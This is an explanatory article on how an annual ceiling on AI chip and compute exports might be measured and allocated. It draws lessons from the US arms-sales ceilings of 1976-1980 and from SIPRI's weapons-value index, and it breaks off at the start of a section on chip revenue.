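# Annual Ceilings on the Computing Power and Model Capability That AI Companies Export

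## What an annual ceiling on AI exports would count

An annual ceiling on AI exports would be a legal limit on the total computing power, or the total model capability, that AI companies send abroad in a year. One government could set it for its own companies, or several could agree on a total and divide it. In the late 1970s, the United States put yearly dollar ceilings on its arms sales. As of December 2026, no known law or published proposal caps the yearly exports of each AI developer. The evidence on how a ceiling might work therefore comes from related limits, such as those on what one buyer may receive in a year or on how much computing power one country may hold.

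Governments control AI exports mostly by ruling on individual items or deals. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues the rules. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which focuses on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary. He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and said the previous administration had paid too much attention to kinds of chips and too little to the total.

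### Ceilings, thresholds and licences

Suppose three American companies each have an order for 10,000 AI chips from the same country, 30,000 in all. *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses this case to argue against country caps. Under an aggregate ceiling of 25,000 chips a year, 5,000 could not be exported, and someone would have to decide which companies' chips to hold back.

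If a threshold replaced the ceiling, only orders above 12,000 chips would need permission. All three orders fall below it, so all 30,000 chips would leave, as would any number of further orders of the same size. Under case-by-case licensing, an official looks at each buyer and each intended use, and might approve two orders and refuse one. Then 20,000 chips would leave, but nobody would have set that total in advance, and the next year's could be 5,000 or 200,000.

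Most of the numbers in AI policy are thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. Those four would ban training runs above a set size, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, but a developer could still carry out any number of smaller runs. Some rules combine case-by-case review with a limit on the total. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China one at a time, and the exporter must also show that its total shipments there are no more than half its American shipments of the same chip.

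### The ways AI leaves a country

| What goes abroad | Who the exporter is | What one could count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and servers sold to foreign buyers | Chip designer, server maker or distributor | Chips, or their combined peak speed |
| Chips that a company installs in its own data centre abroad | Cloud company | The same, by location |
| Computing power rented to foreigners | Cloud company or data-centre operator | Capacity reserved, or operations performed |
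| API access (use of a model over the internet) | Model developer | Requests, or operations performed |
| Model weights (the file of learned numbers), sold or released | Model developer | Copies, or some measure of what the model can do |

Even the first row is complicated. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) notes that factories outside the United States make all of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and H200. A chip can therefore go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. US export rules still apply because they also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within one, so the "exporter" may be a distributor in Singapore.

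When a cloud company builds a data centre abroad for itself, ownership stays with the company, so an American-owned data centre in Brazil could count either as an export to Brazil or as American capacity located abroad. BIS leaned towards the second view in November 2026, when it imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries but exempted recipients with American headquarters if the supplier reports to BIS.

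Renting is the most legally disputed channel. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers as data centres were built to serve these companies. The November rule reversed the advice for large amounts of computing power provided to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that existing law gives BIS all of that authority.

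API access and weights belong to the model developer, which often owns few of the chips it uses. The November rule covers API access only indirectly. It requires a licence when large amounts of rented computing power are used to train or supply models for Chinese entities, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Weights cannot be counted at all. A developer who posts them for download exports them everywhere in a single act, and nobody can know how many copies are made afterwards. A ceiling on weights would need some measure of the model's capability, which is a separate problem.

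The same chips could also be counted several times. Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, the operator rents them to an American developer, and the developer uses them to serve customers in Japan through an API. Those chips would appear in three rows of the table. A ceiling covering all the channels would have to count at only one stage or subtract the overlaps, and subtracting them requires knowing who uses each data centre and for what.

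### FLOP, TPP and H100-equivalents

"Compute" means computing power used to train or run AI. People use the word for both an amount of work, measured in FLOP, and a speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

A project can need fast hardware but few total operations, or the reverse. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the total operations and hardware speed needed for 36 technical advances behind current language models. The experiments for the Transformer, the basic design of those models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on hardware capable of only 85 trillion FLOP/s. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware capable of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s. ZeRO could therefore have been developed under a tight cap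 on total operations, and the Transformer under a tight cap on hardware speed.

American chip rules use a speed, total processing performance or TPP. BIS set out the current formula in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels out this difference.

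Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same with 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at half the speed. When a chip's TPP differs between number formats, BIS uses the highest value. It ignores the faster rates that some chips reach on "sparse" data by skipping zeros.

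TPP can be added up across chips, which makes it usable for a ceiling. A thousand H100s come to 15.8 million TPP. The November 2026 rule on renting applies above 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s.

Researchers more often use H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, calculates them by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure usually agrees with TPP, but not always. A chip that ran 4-bit operations three times as fast as 8-bit ones would have a TPP 50% higher than its 8-bit speed implies, and the higher figure would count toward a ceiling set in TPP.

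Both units rest on the manufacturer's specifications, and Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy for real performance. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, which matters a great deal for running large models. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which set the terms for H200 sales, addresses this problem by requiring a chip to fall below both 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory bandwidth. A threshold can apply two tests to each chip, but a ceiling needs a single number that can be added up across chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index for comparing hardware that runs models, which includes memory and communication between chips, but no export rule uses it yet.

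### Stock, flow and use

A stock is how much computing power exists at a given date, and a flow is how much arrives over a period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The flow in the third quarter of 2026 included 2 million of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom.

An annual ceiling limits how much computing power a country can import each year, so the total it holds can keep growing. If the ceiling were 1 million H100-equivalents a year, the country could hold 5 million after five years, less whatever had worn out, without the exporting government ever exceeding its own limit. A government worried about a rival's total capacity would want to cap that total. But such a cap has to account for chips the rival makes itself, which are harder to track than exports.

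Peak capacity also differs from computation performed. An H100 running at full speed for a year would carry out about 6 × 10²² 8-bit operations, and one left in a crate would carry out none, but both count as 15,800 TPP. Capacity is the natural thing to cap for chips because it is known on the day of shipment. Computation performed seems a better fit for rented computing power and API access, and the provider could meter it. Converting between the two measures is difficult because a buyer can use a chip for several years, while a customer who rents one for a year can use it only for that year. If both use up the same share of a ceiling, the rule favours sales over rentals, which is odd because the exporter can cut off a rental but cannot take back a sale.

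### The nearest relatives

The rule closest to an annual ceiling was a January 2025 provision, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025). It allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, to a single final recipient without a licence. The limit applied to each buyer rather than to the exporter's total, so Nvidia could have supplied a thousand such buyers, and a buyer who wanted more could apply for a licence. The exception was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip allocations, which BIS never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that BIS deleted the exception in November 2026.

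In his letter, Moolenaar proposed capping China's total computing power, including chips made in China, at 10% of the American total. BIS would approve or refuse sales based on how much computing power they would add. The exports permitted in a given year could therefore be large, or zero if Chinese-made chips had already brought the total up to the cap.

Other licensing proposals take quantity into account but don't set a yearly total per company. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have national agencies consider the number of chips in an order along with the buyer and the purpose. A draft American rule that leaked in March 2026 would have sorted buyers into tiers by how much computing power they wanted, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The government withdrew the draft before issuing the rule. Barnett discusses computing budgets that reset at intervals,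 such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. Like an annual ceiling, such a budget caps the total over a period, but it limits how much a developer may compute rather than how much it may export.

### What the author of a ceiling has to decide

A government must first choose the ceiling's unit, which could be dollars, chips, TPP or operations, and then its level. It can set the level as an absolute figure or tie it to a base, such as exports in an earlier year. The base year matters a lot because the market is growing so fast. If sales double every year, a ceiling at the level of two years ago cuts exports to a quarter of what companies would otherwise ship. Announcing a future base year also gives companies a reason to ship as much as possible during that year. For the H200, BIS chose a moving base, all American shipments of the chip since its launch, so each domestic sale enlarges the Chinese allowance.

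Most governments would exempt their allies. The AI Diffusion Rule left exports to 18 friendly destinations almost unrestricted, unless the buyer's parent company had its headquarters elsewhere, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Exemptions can leave a ceiling with little effect if most of the trade goes to exempt countries, or if those countries re-export the goods.

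Officials would also have to divide the total among exporters, which is the point of ITIF's example. They could serve whoever applies first, allocate shares by past sales, or hold an auction. Serving the first applicant would encourage one company to sign a contract for all 25,000 chips in January. Allocating by past sales would favour the incumbent, which in AI chips is Nvidia. ITIF objects that any method has the government picking winners. This objection is fair, and it applies to ceilings in a way that it does not apply to thresholds.

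A ceiling also needs some adjustment for growth, because two trends change its effect in opposite ways. Chip output is rising quickly, so a fixed ceiling in TPP restricts a larger share of trade each year. But the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three a year, by an estimate that Barnett cites, so the same ceiling allows companies to export more capability. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025) reports that a leaked draft of the AI Diffusion Rule scheduled an increase in the default limit for a country, from 507 million TPP (about 32,000 H100s) in 2025 to 1,020 million (about 64,000) by 2027.

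The last decision is how to penalize a breach of the ceiling. Blame is harder to assign than when a company ships without a licence, because every seller may have had its papers in order, unless officials divided the total beforehand and kept a running count. A government could subtract the excess from the next year's ceiling, fine the last company to ship, or stop all exports until January. It could also penalize the importing country. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

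## The United States ceilings on arms sales, 1976 to 1980

The Defense Department's sales of arms and services to foreign governments grew from $953 million in fiscal year 1970 to $13.4 billion in 1978, according to *Improperly Subsidizing the Foreign Military Sales Program* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Pearson (1980), in *U.S. Arms Transfer Policy*, attributes the growth largely to the oil wealth of Middle Eastern buyers and to the Nixon administration's policy of arming regional powers, such as Iran, so that American troops would not have to defend them.

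As sales grew, Congress also lost control over the amount of weapons the United States exported. In earlier decades the country gave most of these weapons away, so Congress controlled the amount by voting the money. Sales did not need this funding because the buyers paid. In the testimony *Conventional Arms Transfer*, Fasick (1979), director of GAO's International Division, traces Congress's demand for a larger role to this change.

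### Congress's ceiling and Ford's veto

In the spring of 1976 Congress passed a foreign aid bill, S. 2662, that set an annual ceiling of $9.0 billion on exports of military equipment and services. The ceiling covered both government sales, in which the Pentagon buys from the manufacturer and sells to the foreign government, and commercial exports, in which the manufacturer sells directly under a licence. The bill passed the Senate by 51 to 35 and the House by 215 to 185, short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

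President Gerald Ford vetoed the bill on 7 May. His message, printed as the U.S. Senate's *Veto—S. 2662* (1976), deals mostly with other parts of the bill, especially a procedure that would let Congress block individual sales by majority vote of both houses. He argued that the ceiling would force officials to judge sales by "their relationship to the volume of other, unrelated transactions" instead of on their merits. If Iran bought several billion dollars of aircraft in the winter, for example, officials might have to refuse a small, harmless order from Kenya in August because the year's allowance had run out.

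Ford was right that a ceiling works this way, and ITIF makes much the same complaint about country caps on chips. This is a fault if only some sales do harm, because officials should then judge each sale separately. But if the harm comes from accumulation, as in an arms race, reviewing sales one at a time may not prevent it.

Ford also argued that a self-imposed ceiling would make it harder to get other arms suppliers to cooperate on the mutual limits the United States was seeking. A government that has already cut its own sales has less to offer in exchange.

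Congress then passed a new bill, which Ford signed on 30 June. The U.S. Congress' *International Security Assistance and Arms Export Control Act of 1976* (1976) replaced the $9.0 billion figure with a "sense of the Congress", an opinion without legal force, that the combined value of government and commercial sales in any year "should not exceed current levels". Pearson summarizes this as a rule that sales were not to exceed 1976 levels, which overstates its force. The law also required the president to study arms sales policy and report within a year, and urged him to seek a conference of the main suppliers and buyers.

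The compromise dropped the limit on total sales but kept Congress's power over individual sales above certain thresholds. According to GAO, the executive had to notify Congress of any government sale worth $25 million or more, or $7 million or more for major defence equipment. The two houses then had 30 days to block the sale by resolution, unless the president declared an emergency. Ford had called such resolutions unconstitutional in May. By the end of 1980 Congress had not blocked any major sale, according to Pearson, though its objections had changed the terms of at least one, in which Jordan received Hawk missiles on fixed mounts instead of mobile ones.

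### What Carter's directive counted

Jimmy Carter campaigned in 1976 on reducing arms sales. On 13 May 1977, four months after taking office, he signed an order to the executive branch usually known as PD-13 (Office of the Historian, *Presidential Directive/NSC–13*). It required officials to bring new arms commitments in fiscal year 1978, which began in October 1977, below the total for fiscal year 1977, and it set further reductions in each later year as a goal. The directive gave no dollar figure and excluded a good deal from the total.

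The ceiling covered only "weapons and weapons-related items". It did not cover construction, although Pearson notes that construction made up a major part of American military sales to Saudi Arabia. Sales to NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand were exempt because the United States had defence treaties with them. It is less clear whether sales to Israel were exempt. The directive included a promise to honour "historic responsibilities" for Israel's security, and Pearson lists Israel among the exempt buyers. But Carter's own statements of the ceiling exempt only NATO and the three Pacific allies, so sales to Israel apparently counted towards it.

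Commercial exports, about 15% of American arms transfers in 1977, also fell outside the ceiling. The ceiling covered two government programmes: Foreign Military Sales, and the Military Assistance Program, which gave weapons away. The 1976 law had already closed much of this gap by barring companies from selling major defence equipment worth more than $25 million directly to most countries. Those larger sales had to go through the government, so they counted towards the ceiling. Congress later raised the limit to $35 million. GAO (1980) found that the limit had directly affected only a few manufacturers, and that other factors also tended to keep large sales out of the commercial channel.

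Officials counted new agreements instead of deliveries, which often came years later. This let them apply the ceiling while they could still refuse a sale, but some agreements never led to deliveries. GAO (1979) reported that early in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution, Iran cancelled or the Defense Department reduced about $10.6 billion of Iran's $12.6 billion in orders. Any cancelled order signed since October 1977 had counted against the ceiling, even though the weapons never left the United States.

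PD-13 set the ceiling in constant 1976 dollars, to remove the effect of inflation. It also barred the United States from being the first to bring an advanced weapon into a region if the weapon significantly raised combat capability there, and from selling a new system before American forces had it in service. The president could make exceptions to any of these rules, including the dollar limit, in "extraordinary circumstances" or to preserve a regional balance.

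### Dividing up the total for 1978

To apply the ceiling, officials needed to know how much they had already sold. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* required the State and Defense departments to develop a system that would record each signed offer within five days. Staff would track sales above $100 million individually, by hand if necessary, and forecast the total of smaller ones statistically. A change agreed with a buyer to the scope of an existing contract would count in the year in which it happened.

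Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wanted the monthly reports in the second half of the year to be accurate to within 5%. On a ceiling of about $8.5 billion, that margin is more than $400 million, over half of the cut Carter eventually chose. Even if the system had worked as specified, officials could have spent much of the year unsure whether they were meeting the target.

A later Brzezinski memorandum of the same title, written for Carter shortly before he announced the ceiling on 1 February 1978, divides up the allowance:

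| Fiscal year 1978 | Billions of 1978 dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline: sales in fiscal year 1977 to non-exempt countries | 9.3 |
| Signed agreements and offers awaiting signature | −2.4 |
| Reserve for ammunition, spare parts and support for weapons already sold | −1.2 |
| Reserve for military grants | −0.1 |
| Other commitments, apparently small sales | −1.6 |
| Discretionary balance | 4.0 |
| Planned cut of 8% of the baseline | −0.74 |
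| Available for new weapons systems | 3.26 |

The row for other commitments is an inference. The published table lists commitments of $3.7 billion but gives their total as $5.3 billion, and Brzezinski mentions an allocation for small cases in the text that would explain the difference.

More than half of the baseline was therefore already taken up before anyone chose among new requests. The cut could come only from the remaining $4.0 billion, so cutting the whole baseline by 8% meant cutting that remainder by nearly a fifth. Carter seems to have seen the danger of the reserves growing. Beside the figure of 1.2, he wrote that the Defense Department should have "firm orders" not to exceed it.

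Aircraft for the Middle East would take up much of what remained. Brzezinski expected that package to use between $1.5 billion and $2.0 billion of the year's allowance, but said it could reach $3.5 billion, more than all the money available for new systems. Clement Zablocki, who chaired the House committee responsible for foreign affairs, worried that strategically important countries would get their weapons first and leave smaller ones to compete for what was left.

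For the rest, Brzezinski proposed that officials list expected sales at the start of each year, rank them by priority and update the list monthly. Every sale would still go through the usual review of its effects on arms control, human rights and the buyer's economy. The ceiling would add a test to these case-by-case decisions rather than replace them as Ford had feared.

The best argument for the policy is that, with a ranked list and a fixed sum, an official who favours a sale must say which other sale should give way. Under ordinary review, the official has to show only that the sale is acceptable. Brzezinski expected the list to force the bureaucracy to think about such trade-offs. Carter approved the first year's list. When the ceiling was criticised as arbitrary, Lucy Benson, the under secretary of state who oversaw arms sales, replied that it was no more arbitrary than a budget.

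Carter's advisers disagreed about the size of the cut, and he chose 8%, the figure the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted. Brzezinski and the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred 5%, which they thought the government could meet and probably beat. The Defense Department and the budget office wanted at least 5% in 1978 and at least 10% by the end of two years. The press had just reported a forecast that all arms sales, including those outside the ceiling, would reach $13.2 billion, and some stories accused the administration of sleight of hand. Supporters of the 8% option argued that a smaller cut would lack credibility and that, with inflation at about 7%, an 8% cut would reduce sales slightly even in current dollars.

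The fall in current dollars was small. The table's $9.3 billion baseline is in 1978 dollars, so it includes a year of inflation. At 7% inflation, actual sales in 1977 would have been about $8.7 billion, and the ceiling of $8.55 billion was less than 2% below that. American Foreign Relations, an online reference work, describes sales as falling from $9.3 billion to $8.6 billion and then $8.4 billion. This comparison makes the fall look steeper because it mixes dollars of different years.

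Carter's statement on the next year's ceiling, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, shows the calculation openly. In millions of dollars:

8,551 (1978 ceiling) + 616 (inflation at 7.2%) − 733 (policy cut) = 8,434 (1979 ceiling)

The cut of $733 million is 8% of $9,167 million, the old ceiling adjusted for inflation. In current dollars, the ceiling fell by only $117 million, or 1.4%. Both percentages are correct, but adjusting for inflation made the new ceiling depend on an estimate. If the inflation estimate had been one percentage point higher, the new ceiling would have been about $79 million higher, which is two-thirds of the reduction in current dollars.

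### What the auditors found

The 1978 ceiling depended on the 1977 total, which the Defense Department did not know. In November 1977 the agency that kept the accounts disclosed that its $9.9 billion estimate of all foreign military sales that year was $1.4 billion too low. GAO's *Arms Sales Ceiling Based on Inconsistent and Erroneous Data* (1978) found substantial errors in the correction, partly because the agency had treated price changes inconsistently. The agency had overstated the sales subject to the ceiling by $594 million. With the correct baseline, the announced reduction of $695 million was only $66 million.

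The $695 million appears to be Carter's 8% cut in 1977 dollars, equivalent to the $0.74 billion in Brzezinski's table. Subtracting the overstatement would leave $101 million, so GAO must have made another adjustment to reach $66 million. With either figure, the real cut was about 1%.

A year later, GAO's *The Defense Department's Systems of Accounting* (1979) found about $1.1 billion of errors and inconsistencies in the 1977 figures and estimated that correct figures might have lowered the 1978 ceiling by $420 million. Carter calculated the 1979 ceiling from the 1978 one, so by the same arithmetic the 1979 ceiling was also too high, by about $414 million.

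The evidence is against newspapers' suspicion that officials hurried contracts through in 1977 to raise the baseline. Officials had the opportunity, because Carter announced the base year with more than four months of it left. But Brzezinski told Carter in a secret memorandum that the administration had approved fewer sales in that period than Ford's had a year earlier. He attributed the high total to $6 billion of deals that Ford's government had agreed to but not yet put into formal offers.

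At the end of the first year, Carter announced that sales under the ceiling had come to $8.54 billion, about $10 million below the limit. According to Fasick's testimony, officials stayed under it by counting only part of a sale of F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia. Congress had approved the sale at an estimated $2.5 billion, but the administration counted $1.5 billion in 1978 and left the rest for later ceilings. GAO called this "mortgaging the future" and said that officials now used the method often. Had they counted the whole sale, the year's total would have been about $9.5 billion, above both the ceiling and the $9.3 billion baseline. The ceiling applied to new commitments, and the government had committed itself to the whole sale. Spreading the sale over several years would have made sense if the ceiling had applied to deliveries.

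Total government arms sales rose as well, from $11.2 billion in fiscal year 1977, by GAO's count, to $13.4 billion in 1978. Fasick described the 1978 level as the highest in history, even though the government claimed to be setting an example. The ceiling did not cover roughly a third of the value, mainly because of the exemptions for allies and construction. Carter had never promised to limit the exempt sales, so their growth did not break the ceiling.

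GAO also followed 50 requests from the buyer's first expression of interest to the final decision, and found that the review process differed little from the one before PD-13. Officials would brief a foreign government, invite its officers to a demonstration and help them write a study of their needs, and by the time a formal request arrived it was hard to refuse. Precedent also made requests hard to refuse. One country that had bought American ships in the early 1970s later asked for equipment for a large number of smaller ones. Officials justified the sale by saying that the new ships would replace older vessels, but reviewers gave little thought to the fact that the new ships had ten times the capability of the old ones. A dollar total would not have shown this difference either, which is one argument against using money as the unit for a ceiling.

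Price concessions also affected the count. According to GAO's *Cost Waivers Under the Foreign Military Sales Program*, the Defense Department authorized or considered about $500 million of waivers in the 15 months after the 1976 law. A waiver lowers what the buyer pays, and therefore the recorded value of the sale, without changing the weapons.

The administration pointed to the requests it had refused as evidence of restraint, but GAO found no systematic record of refusals and no consistent definition of one. Officials gave Congress a list of refusals, but several predated the policy and one came nine months after they submitted the list. In two cases the government reported a refusal even though it sold or released the item. Officials had also headed off a possible $2 billion sale of ships, but they left it off the list because they feared a domestic row over the economic cost. GAO did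 not say whether the ceiling was the reason they headed off the sale.

The executive branch withheld many documents from GAO's auditors and prevented many officials from discussing individual decisions. The auditors' final assessment, *Opportunities To Improve Decisionmaking and Oversight of Arms Sales* (1979), nevertheless called the administration's evidence of restraint "not convincing". It recommended judging requests against criteria set in advance for each country. The State Department agreed that more detailed criteria were essential but thought they would reduce its flexibility.

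### Talks with other suppliers

Carter hoped that the ceiling would persuade other governments to limit their own sales. PD-13 acknowledged that restraint by one country could have only limited effect. The Soviet Union mattered most because, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, it exported $4.7 billion of arms in 1976, compared with $5.9 billion for the United States and less than $1 billion for France, the next largest supplier.

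After American prodding, the Soviet government agreed to begin formal talks in Washington in December 1977, according to *New talks on arms*, a New Zealand Press Association report from that November. American officials believed that Western countries would find it difficult to limit their arms sales without a Soviet understanding. The two sides met four times in about a year. According to American Foreign Relations, they agreed on some principles and terminology but never on specific controls.

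The fourth meeting, in Mexico City, was supposed to establish a framework for restraint, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Arms sales talks on attain*. The State Department had predicted "concrete results". NZPA's *Arms-limit talks sag* reports that the meeting ended on 15 December 1978 with an agreement only to meet again in Helsinki, with no date set.

The dispute was over which regions to discuss. Pearson writes that the Soviet side wanted to talk about American arms for the Middle East and Asia, including China. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, later complaining to Carter that the American representatives had walked out. Carter replied that the talks should begin with places where neither country had long-standing commitments. His examples of such commitments were South Korea and Japan for the United States, and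 Vietnam and Ethiopia for the Soviet Union. Starting there would have made agreement easier, but it would have delayed discussion of many of the most important customers.

The Soviet government said in the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the Soviet Government* that the two sides' approaches had begun to converge on some questions before the United States sharply changed course and declined to hold an agreed meeting. It had also proposed reconvening the talks by March 1979. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown* reports that American officials met on 6 March and decided to look for an agenda that both sides could accept. Gromyko told Carter that his government was prepared to resume the talks, but they did not resume.

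Ford had predicted that a self-imposed ceiling would hinder cooperation. The breakdown doesn't show that he was right, because the dispute was about regions, not about what the United States had already given up. Carter had hoped that other suppliers would follow the American example, but GAO found that they seemed ready to make the sales that the United States refused. GAO had little evidence for this, since no other supplier openly published its sales. The ceiling was also a poor test of whether leading by example can work, because it made only a small cut in one part of a record total.

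### How the ceiling ended

When Carter announced the 1979 ceiling, he said his decision for 1980 would depend on concrete progress by other suppliers. They made none, and Pearson records that Carter did not reduce the 1980 ceiling. American Foreign Relations dates Carter's decision to abandon the ceiling to 1979 and cites pressure from the arms industry and supporters of Israel, along with growing Soviet activity in the Third World. Carter had already been approving very large sales. In February 1978, the month he announced the first ceiling, he authorized the sale of 200 combat aircraft to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel. Six months later, he gave preliminary approval to the sale of $12 billion of weapons to Iran.

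On 8 July 1981 Ronald Reagan signed a new directive that treated arms exports as a way to strengthen allies against the Soviet Union, and he dropped the ceiling. He did not need a vote in Congress, because after Ford's veto no binding limit on total arms sales had become law.

Sales under the government programme rose from $8.2 billion in fiscal year 1981 to $20.9 billion in 1982. The end of the ceiling explains at most part of that rise. A single package for Saudi Arabia, which included radar aircraft and which the Senate nearly blocked in 1981, was worth $8.5 billion. The 1981 total, from before Reagan's policy took effect, was well below the $13.4 billion of 1978, when the ceiling was in force. A few very large orders could change the yearly total far more than Carter's 8% cuts did.

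## Why sales value is a poor measure of what is exported

A dollar ceiling limits arms effectively only if a dollar buys about the same amount of weaponry in every sale. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose database of arms transfers goes back to 1950, avoids this assumption by measuring major weapons in its own unit. That unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), reflects what a weapon can do, not what the buyer paid.

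SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* gives three reasons for not adding up sale prices. Many deals have no reliable price figures. Where a reliable price exists, it usually covers a whole package, which may include spare parts, ammunition and training. Discounts and loan terms also affect what the buyer pays, and these are often secret. A government that licenses every sale could demand the missing figures, so the first and third problems would matter less to it than to SIPRI. But package prices would still be a problem, and so would gifts. An aircraft given as aid adds nothing to total sales value, although the recipient can use it just as well as one it bought.

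### How a weapon gets its value

SIPRI starts with a core set of weapons whose unit production costs are public. Most of them are American, according to *How Big Is the International Arms Trade?* (Perlo Freeman 2018). SIPRI converts the costs into constant 1990 prices and assumes that cost roughly reflects military usefulness, so a $10 million aircraft counts twice as much as a $5 million one.

For every other weapon, SIPRI's researchers look for the closest match in the core set. They compare weight, speed, range and payload, then features such as electronics, engine and armament, and the year of production. This method gave the Su-30MK, an advanced Russian fighter, the same value as the American F-35.

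The researchers then adjust for condition. A weapon that has already served in another country's forces counts for 40% of the value of a new one, or 66% if the supplier has significantly refurbished it. They multiply each value by the number of items delivered that year and add up the results. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* gives examples from 2025. The United States delivered six new F-15s to Qatar at 75 million TIV each, or 450 million in total. France delivered four used Rafales to Croatia. A new Rafale is worth 55 million TIV, so each used one counted as 22 million and the four together as 88 million.

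Money therefore enters the index only through the production costs of the core weapons, so a discount or a gift makes no difference. *Measuring International Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel, 2012) describes two deals with very different prices per unit of TIV. Chile bought 146 used Marder armoured vehicles from Germany for a reported $9.5 million, or about $65,000 each, and SIPRI values each of them at 0.7 million TIV. The United States paid $3 billion for 345 Lakota helicopters of German design, which SIPRI values at 2.2 million TIV each. Per unit of TIV, the helicopters cost more than 40 times as much as the vehicles. Two-thirds of the helicopter price was for 20 years of support, but even without that support they cost 14 times as much per unit. Under a dollar ceiling, the Marders would have used almost none of the year's allowance.

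### German arms exports in 2011, measured three ways

Holtom and colleagues also compared SIPRI's figures for German exports in 2011 with those of the German government and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for the US Congress.

| Source | Deliveries in 2011 | New business in 2011 | What the delivery figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIPRI | 1.2 billion TIV | Not measured | Major weapons and some components |
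| CRS | $1.6 billion | $100 million in agreements | All weapons, spare parts, construction, training and services |
| German government | €1.3 billion ($1.65 billion) | €5.4 billion ($6.9 billion) in licences | "War weapons" only |

Holtom and colleagues call the similarity between the three delivery figures a coincidence. CRS counts a much wider range of goods than the German government does, so its total should be well above the German one. They conclude that CRS probably underestimated deliveries.

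The figures for new business differ by a factor of almost 70. Part of the gap comes from comparing licences with signed agreements, and exporters do not use every licence. When a country publishes only the value of its licences, SIPRI counts half of it as a rough estimate of deliveries. Counting at a different stage can even reverse the trend. From 2010 to 2011 the value of German licences rose from €4.7 billion to €5.4 billion, while deliveries of war weapons fell from €2.1 billion to €1.3 billion and SIPRI's measure fell by half.

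Estimates of the world total vary widely too, from $54.1 billion to $188 billion for 2014, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Just how big is the international arms trade?* Both figures come from parts of the US government, and they differ mainly in their treatment of American companies' direct sales. A law could settle such questions by defining what counts and when, but until it does, a dollar total is no more objective than an index.

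### The limits of the index

SIPRI's TIV excludes small arms, trucks, ammunition, most components, repair and support services, and technology transfers. SIPRI also values equipment without regard to the user, so an F-16 counts the same in a well-trained air force as in a poorly trained one.

The weights are judgements, and outsiders cannot fully check them. Perlo Freeman reports that SIPRI does not disclose the criteria for comparing weapons with the core set, that a single staff member decides the values, and that nobody has peer-reviewed them since the early 2000s. He still considers the TIV the best available measure of the volume of the arms trade. Researchers who want to know whether transfers to a region are rising can tolerate some doubtful weights, as long as SIPRI applies them consistently. Under a legal ceiling, however, a company could lose a contract over one weight, so the government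 would have to publish its weights and give exporters a way to challenge them.

### The same revenue from two generations of chips

Officials can calculate an AI chip's TPP, the measure of peak speed in American chip rules, from the manufacturer's specifications, so they would not need to judge which older product a new chip most resembles.

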